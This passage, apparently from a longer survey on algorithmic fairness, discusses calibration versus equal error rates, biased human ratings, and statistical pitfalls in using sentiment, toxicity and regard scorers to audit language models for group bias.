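If the two criteria can't both hold, it matters whether each one really measures fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He mainly disputes ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants had a "high risk" score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants, although the scores were roughly calibrated by race. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, also note that ProPublica gave no clear argument for treating such a difference as discrimination.

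Long imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a class. In each section, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve one, and the rest deserve an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of deserving A papers that get a B | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

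Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that this mistake was four times as likely in his section as in Section 1. Long replies that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues that a difference is unfair only if someone can complain that it is, and that nobody can if it gives nobody a reason to prefer another group. Equalizing the rates would also mean grading Section 2 more leniently or Section 1 more harshly, which seems unjustified.

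Long considers calibration necessary for fairness once decision makers have set appropriate thresholds. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone who scores 8. The judges then detain Black defendants at a lower real risk, as if they had openly set a lower risk threshold for Black defendants.

The grading example, however, does not explain why the teacher recognises 80% of the B papers in both sections but misgrades 10% of the A papers in one and 40% in the other. Section 2's A papers may be closer to the borderline. The same paper would then get the same grade in either section, and Filbert would have no complaint. But the teacher might instead have taken each section's overall quality into account, and then Filbert's paper could have earned an A in Section 1. The calibrated score in the constructed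 case also depends on the group. A text with x = 1 gets 0.5 if it comes from group A and 0.7 if it comes from group B, so its writer has a reason to prefer one group. Long's argument is therefore convincing for a scorer that ignores the group, but much less so for one that achieves calibration by using it.

A system may infer the group without being told. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested a language model on scoring essays and on identifying the students' first-language background. Among students whose background the model identified correctly, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers of English than for native ones. This doesn't show that identifying the students' background caused the larger errors.

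The main reason to care about errors among people with the same true value, given by Kleinberg and colleagues, is that people in the negative class of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. In response, Long argues that decision makers don't know who those people are and can only act on the risk they see. Brian Hedden, another philosopher, also argues that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. A reply to Hedden on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website objects that his argument doesn't cover most machine learning, where predictions about one person rely on data from many others. This objection has some force for sentiment scores that use group averages, because one person's score then depends partly on other people's messages.

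In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the other half of Long's position. He argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's harmless members face detention, the damage may grow faster than the number of people detained. Unequal rates can also be a sign of miscalibration, so they give auditors a reason to investigate. If a sentiment system flags a large share of one customer group's calm messages as angry, staff could come to distrust the whole group.

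### Calibrated scores can be uninformative

Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A system that gave all eight texts in the example a score of 0.30 would be calibrated for both groups, because 0.30 is each group's average true score, but it would not distinguish between the texts. A system that gave group A's texts their exact true scores and all of group B's texts 0.30 would also be calibrated, but a support desk could use it to find the angriest messages only in group A. Mean absolute errors would show this difference, at 0 for group A and 0.10 for group B.

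Ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved this for yes-or-no truths. With squared error, a group's average calibration gap is at most

2 × √(excess error / the group's share of the population),

where the excess error is how much worse the model does than the best possible predictor that knows the group. For an excess error of 0.001, the limit is about 0.09 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.20 for one that makes up a tenth. So the guarantee is weakest for small groups, which are also the hardest to check. The square root means that small losses of accuracy can hide larger calibration gaps. In the constructed case, ignoring the group raised the mean squared error by only 0.01 but miscalibrated each group by 0.1.

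Ordinary training favours calibration, usually at the expense of separation. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that people should accept calibration as a fairness criterion only for applications where they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

### Biased ratings make a biased system look calibrated

Every calibration check treats the human ratings as the truth. Suppose annotators rate group B's texts 0.10 too low, and a system learns to reproduce their ratings. Among group B's texts with a score of 0.30, the average rating is also 0.30, so the system passes, although unbiased readers would have given those texts 0.40. A system that scored them 0.40 would fail because it would appear to overrate group B. Collecting more ratings from the same annotators would reduce random error but not this bias.

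In 1971, Thorndike objected that earlier work on test bias assumed that the later result a test predicts was itself a perfect and unbiased measure. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT might be biased against Black students even though it overpredicts their grades, if the grades are even more biased. Long raises the same problem with COMPAS, since courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record only who was rearrested, which policing affects.

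For this reason, a finding of no bias relative to human raters is only as reliable as the raters' own scores. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by language, gender or task in its core collection of French essays, where the human raters agreed strongly. Strong agreement rules out much random error, but raters can also agree because they share a bias.

One remedy is to check scores against ratings from the group concerned, as Dorn and colleagues did with African American annotators. Studies of toxicity scores show that this can be difficult. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examines whether decisions to remove online comments match what each demographic group considers toxic. Only about five people rated each comment, and the smaller groups supplied too few ratings to train separate models. The study therefore trains one model on everyone's ratings to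 fill in the missing decisions, then calibrates its removal rates to each group's own ratings of toxicity. For small groups, the standard used to check the scores therefore comes partly from a model trained mostly on other people's ratings.

Members of a group may also disagree, or judge a text differently depending on who wrote it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined posts containing reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group use among themselves. Annotators judged each post twice, once as if its author belonged to the group and once as if not. The study compared their judgements with identity-attack scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier, and found that calibration differed from slur to slur. Perspective scores only the words, so it gives a post the same score in both cases, even if the annotators judge them differently.

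## What does a score gap show when the scorer itself may be biased?

Many recent studies use sentiment scores to test language models for bias. Researchers ask a model to write about people from different groups, score the texts with a separate sentiment system, and report the score gap as the language model's bias. Error rates can't measure this kind of bias, even with a threshold, because there is no correct sentiment for a story about a baker, for example.

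Human readers can judge how positive the finished story is, so the sentiment system's score can still be wrong. The reported gap therefore combines any real difference between the two sets of texts with any difference in the scorer's mean signed errors. If a language model had written the eight texts in the example, a researcher might report the 0.06 gap as the model's bias, although it comes entirely from the scorer. The researcher could not detect this mistake without human ratings.

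### Comparing distributions of generated texts

Huang and colleagues introduced the version of this test that compares whole distributions. They had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence that began "My friend is a baker, and we", and another 1,000 with "an accountant" instead. Google's sentiment service tended to score the texts about bakers higher. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13, which means that the shares of the two sets scoring above a threshold differed by 13 percentage points on average over all the thresholds a user might choose.

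Because a model can continue the same opening in many ways, each opening has a distribution of scores. Huang and colleagues summarise these distributions with two measures:

- Individual measure: for each opening, take the distance between the scores for every pair of group words, then average over all pairs and openings.
- Group measure: pool each group's texts from all openings, take the distance between that group's scores and the scores of all texts together, then average over the groups.

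If scores differ in opposite directions after different openings, the differences may cancel in the group measure but not in the individual one. The group measure also tends to be smaller. With two groups of equal size, each group's distance from the pool is half its distance from the other group. If the eight texts all continued one opening, the individual measure would be 0.15 and the group measure 0.075.

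The full test used ten openings for each kind of group word, with 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names. The researchers chose countries that drew especially positive or negative texts from their model, so the country results show extreme cases.

They also tried to reduce the bias. They trained two models of their own, one on Wikipedia and one on news articles, then continued training with a penalty for treating two group words differently. One version of the penalty compared the model's internal representations of the two openings. The other first passed those representations through a small sentiment classifier, so it mainly penalised differences in sentiment. Both versions reduced both measures.

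Human ratings supported this result. With the sentiment penalty, the distance between texts about designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the distance between those about Libya and Iceland fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These comparisons used only 50 texts per opening, and two samples of that size from the same distribution would typically be about 0.06 apart by chance. The gap between designers and accountants therefore fell to roughly the level of noise, while the gap between the countries stayed above it.

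The improvement came with less relevant text. For occupations, the strongest sentiment penalty reduced the share of the news model's continuations that were relevant to the opening from 17.9% to 8.4%, and the share that mentioned the occupation from 9.9% to 2.4%. With too strong a penalty on the internal representations, a model wrote almost the same text about a sheriff as about a designer. A distance near zero can therefore mean that the group word has no effect on what the model writes, which makes the model fair but not very useful.

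These models are old and small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026. The two measures work for any model that generates text.

### Averages by group

Many later studies compare averages. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write 200-word descriptions of people and scored each text from −1 to +1. When the prompt stated the person's race, GPT-4o mini's median score was 0.14 for Black people and 0.08 for White people. This gap of 0.06 is only 3% of the scale, but about as large as the standard deviation of the scores within each group. When the prompt gave only a name typical of the group, the medians were 0.15 and 0.13.

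The direction of a gap can depend on the model. In a comparison of names typical of different generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median score was highest for Baby Boomer names, while Command R+'s was lowest for them.

Missing texts can also distort a comparison. When prompts stated the person's race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all those about White people, half of those about Black people and 48% of those about Asian people. The refusals for Black people all concerned men, so their median of 0.21 describes only women. The refusals for Asian people all concerned women, so their median of 0.10 describes almost only men. Wang and colleagues found no significant gender difference in this model's scores, so gender may not explain the gap, but an auditor should check which texts are missing before comparing groups.

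Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, gave three older GPT models 14 requests, such as one to describe a brave leader. Each request came in nine versions, eight naming a racial or regional group and one naming none. Each model answered every version once, producing 378 responses, 42 per version. A Microsoft sentiment tool scored the responses, and the researchers put the scores on a scale from −1 to +1.

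| Group named in the request | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|
| European | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.54 |
| Indigenous American | 0.51 |
| Native American | 0.48 |
| African American | 0.45 |
| Latino | 0.39 |
| None | 0.35 |
| Indigenous Australian | 0.28 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.27 |

The evidence for real differences is weak, even though the spread looks large, and Guidetti and Ryan draw the same cautious conclusion. With a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.11. An overall test gave p = 0.042, but p rose to 0.145 when the researchers replaced the scores with their ranks. No two groups differed significantly after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. The responses are also not independent, because the same 14 requests recur in every group.

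### Counting neutral texts as zero

To calculate these means, Guidetti and Ryan kept the score of each positive response, reversed the sign of each negative one, and scored every neutral response 0. A group's average can therefore be lower because more of its responses are neutrally worded, even if none are negative. Suppose every positive response scores 0.9 and all the others are neutral. A group with 67% positive responses then averages 0.60, and one with 31% averages 0.28. These match the means for the European and Indigenous Australian versions.

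The coding can also hide negative texts. If 60% of one group's responses score 0.9 and the rest are neutral, at 0, the mean is 0.54. If 80% of another group's responses score 0.9 and the other 20% are strongly negative, at −0.9, the mean is again 0.54.

AlDahoul et al. avoid this problem by reporting two numbers. Net sentiment is the share of positive ratings minus the share of negative ones, so neutral ratings again count as zero. The activation rate is the share of ratings that are not neutral. Together, the two numbers determine the positive, negative and neutral shares. For example, when Nemotron 3 Nano, a small NVIDIA model, rated its simulated mental state after reading false headlines, its net sentiment was −11%, which looks close to neutral. But its activation rate was 100%, so about 45% of the ratings were positive, 55% were negative and none were neutral.

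In another experiment, four recent models rated headlines while playing people of different races, ages and genders. In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, they gave more negative ratings when playing Black people than when playing White people. The ratings came directly from the models, so a separate scorer can't have created this gap. However, the ratings show how a model portrays someone's feelings, which may differ from the tone it would use to write about that person.

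A summary of the shares of positive, neutral and negative texts can also lose information. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) averages the absolute gaps between two groups in these three shares. If one group has 10 percentage points more positive texts and 10 points fewer neutral ones, the average is 6.7 points. The average is the same if it has 10 points more positive texts and 10 points fewer negative ones, although the gap in net sentiment (the positive share minus the negative share) is twice as large.

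### Negative subjects and negative portrayals

Even with a perfect scorer, a low score would not show that a model portrays a group badly, because the subject of the text may itself be negative. Guidetti and Ryan point out, for example, that a request about Indigenous Australians may lead a model to write about colonisation and dispossession.

Some researchers therefore measure regard, which is how favourably a text presents a person or group socially. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gives the example "The man worked as a pimp". Sentiment systems often rate this sentence neutral because it contains no emotional words, but a regard classifier rates it negative because of the occupation's stigma. A text can also have negative sentiment but show high regard, as in a sentence about a town mourning a beloved teacher.

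Haq and Saldías used regard to study how two models respond to different users. They asked the models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or White. Others gave no identity but phrased the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English. The researchers took the classifier's probability of negative regard for each response and subtracted the probability for the original Wikipedia text. The table shows how the results differed from those for White users, or for standard English in the last column.

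| User | Identity stated | Identity implied by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.005 | +0.006 |
| Singaporean | −0.008 | +0.016 |

These effects are small. The largest is 1.6 percentage points, whereas responses about religion and gender differed by 7.8 points when the prompts stated an identity.

The Wikipedia text helps judge whether a model writes more negatively about a grim subject than a human author did. It adds little to the comparison between users, which is fair because they all got the same openings. The Wikipedia score therefore cancels out, as the true score does in a counterfactual pair. The regard classifier could still have influenced the result if the models sometimes answered in the user's dialect, because it may have reacted to the dialect rather than to the portrayal.

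Human-written text is a less informative baseline when its topics are not matched to the model's. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a mean VADER score of 0.135 for sentences by people and 0.260 for sentences by GPT-4o. GPT-4o may score higher because it writes more cheerfully or because it writes about more cheerful topics.

### How a scorer creates a gap

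*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "differential metric bias" for a scorer that gives different results for different groups even when the texts are comparable. The paper tests for this by taking the difference in mean score between two sets of texts and reporting its significance and its size in standard deviations. It applies the test to sentiment, toxicity and regard scorers using WinoBias, a set of sentences that pair occupations with "he" or "she", half of which match gender stereotypes and half of which go against them.

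| Scorer | Difference in mean score | p-value (t-test) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.0005 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Toxicity | 0.0008 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Regard | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

This result is only mildly reassuring. The dataset contains equal numbers of male and female pronouns, so a scorer that marked down every sentence with "she" would probably lower both halves equally and pass. The test also seems to have had very little data. A second, rank-based test gave only two p-values, 0.667 and 1.000, which are typical when two numbers are compared with two others. With so few numbers, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.333, so no bias could be significant, however large.

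Zhang and colleagues also report that a regard scorer gave lower scores to prompts about Muslims than to prompts about Christians in BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia openings that Haq and Saldías used. But the prompts about the two groups come from different articles, so the gap may reflect a real difference in content.

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from texts by men and women. The data are 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their mood. The researchers sorted 16 moods into positive and negative classes, then compared these classes with the labels from word lists, trained classifiers and language models. Error rates apply here because each post, unlike a generated story, has a true class.

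The systems gave the opposite label to men's posts significantly more often than to women's in all 18 combinations of system and post sentiment (positive or negative). In a finer comparison by mood, this was true in 115 of 144 cases, and women's error rate was never significantly higher. The language models had the same bias, although the researchers tested only models small enough to run on their own computers, to protect users' privacy.

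They then estimated how far these errors could distort a comparison between groups. If men and women express an emotion equally often, the apparent excess among women is

(1 − error rate for women) / (1 − error rate for men) − 1.

For example, with error rates of 30% for women and 37% for men, women would appear to express the emotion 11% more often. In the study, this gap exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of system and mood, and peaked at about 50%. It averaged 24% for "excited" and 4% for "annoyed".

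The formula compares a group of only women with a group of only men, so the distortion is smaller in mixed groups. If one group is 60% women and the other 40%, the same error rates produce an apparent difference of about 2%. The formula also leaves out posts in which a system reports an emotion the writer did not have.

Missed emotions can push a mean score in either direction. Suppose a scorer gives positive texts 0.80 and negative texts 0.20, but wrongly gives 0.50 to 20% of men's texts and 10% of women's. If all the texts are positive, men average 0.74 and women 0.77. If all are negative, men average 0.26 and women 0.23. The same fault makes men look less positive in the first case and more positive in the second, so it could go unnoticed in a mixture of both. An auditor should therefore test a scorer on texts similar in tone to those it will score.

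Smirnov and colleagues studied who wrote a text rather than whom it mentions, so their figures do not apply directly to stories about men and women. The figures are more relevant when a language model writes in the voice of a man or a woman.

### Several scorers

One remedy is to use scorers that work in different ways. Huang and colleagues used Google's service, a classifier based on the language model BERT, and a simple count of positive and negative words. On 100 generated sentences, the three scorers' results correlated with human ratings at 0.75, 0.79 and 0.67, respectively. The word count was the least accurate, but the name of a country or occupation could not directly change its score, because its lists contain only opinion words. Using several scorers was especially important here because Google's service had also supplied the labels for training the sentiment penalty. An improvement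 in Google's scores alone might have shown only that the model had adapted to that scorer, but measured bias fell on all three.

*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) also applies three scorers, here to online posts about social groups. It suggests averaging their results, keeping only posts on which they agree, or treating disagreement as a sign that a post is hard to interpret.

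Averaging several scorers' results reduces bias only if their biases differ. If three scorers underrate texts about one group by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, their average underrates them by 0.05. Smirnov and colleagues' results suggest that shared biases are a risk, since word lists, classifiers and language models all did worse on men's posts. Keeping only the posts on which scorers agree may remove more posts from one group than from another, and the remaining posts may not be typical of either group.

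Researchers using several scorers also need the same cut-offs. Smirnov and colleagues treated VADER scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, while the study of African American Vernacular English used −0.5 to 0.5. A text scoring 0.3 is positive in the first study and neutral in the second.

The ISAAC project tests its scorers by checking whether posts about marginalised groups, such as Black or gay people, tend to get more negative scores than posts about White or straight people. This is a poor test for bias, because a scorer biased against those groups would pass it more easily.

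### Human ratings

Human ratings of a sample of the generated texts can show how much of a score gap comes from the scorer. The auditor calculates the scorer's mean signed error for each group, then subtracts the difference between the two means from the gap. Measuring a small gap accurately requires many ratings. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, rating 100 texts per group gives the correction a standard error of about 0.02. Reducing this to 0.005 would take 1,800 texts per group.

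People also disagree and have biases. Huang and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement on sentiment (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Smirnov and colleagues examined a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. Annotators who had to guess the emotion each writer had in mind were wrong 27.8% of the time for texts by men and 23.6% for texts by women. The annotators may have read men's texts less well, or the men may have put less of the emotion into words, in which case no reader could fully remove the difference.

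For texts about groups, an auditor can hide the group word from annotators so they can't react to it. This works for a story about a baker or an accountant, but less well when the rest of the text reveals the group or makes no sense without the word.

### Swapping the group word

A cheaper check uses the scorer alone. The auditor takes the texts that the language model wrote, swaps the group word in each and scores both versions, as in a test with counterfactual pairs. Suppose the mean scores are as follows:

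| | Scored with group A's word | Scored with group B's word |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written about group A | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Texts written about group B | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The study would normally report the gap between the original texts, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. But changing only the word lowers the score by 0.04, whichever group the text was about. With the same word in both sets of texts, the gap is 0.06. The word's effect on the scorer therefore accounts for 0.04 of the original gap, and the rest of the text accounts for 0.06.

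The check should use the generated texts, because a group word may change the score of a short template but not of a long story, or vice versa. But the swap makes some texts, such as a biography of a real person, false or absurd. The remaining 0.06 may still include scorer bias, because the scorer may react to dialect or to other words that the model uses more often for one group. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o mini often described Black people as community organisers. If a scorer rated that phrase too high or too low, swapping "Black" for "White" would not remove the error, and only human ratings could reveal it.
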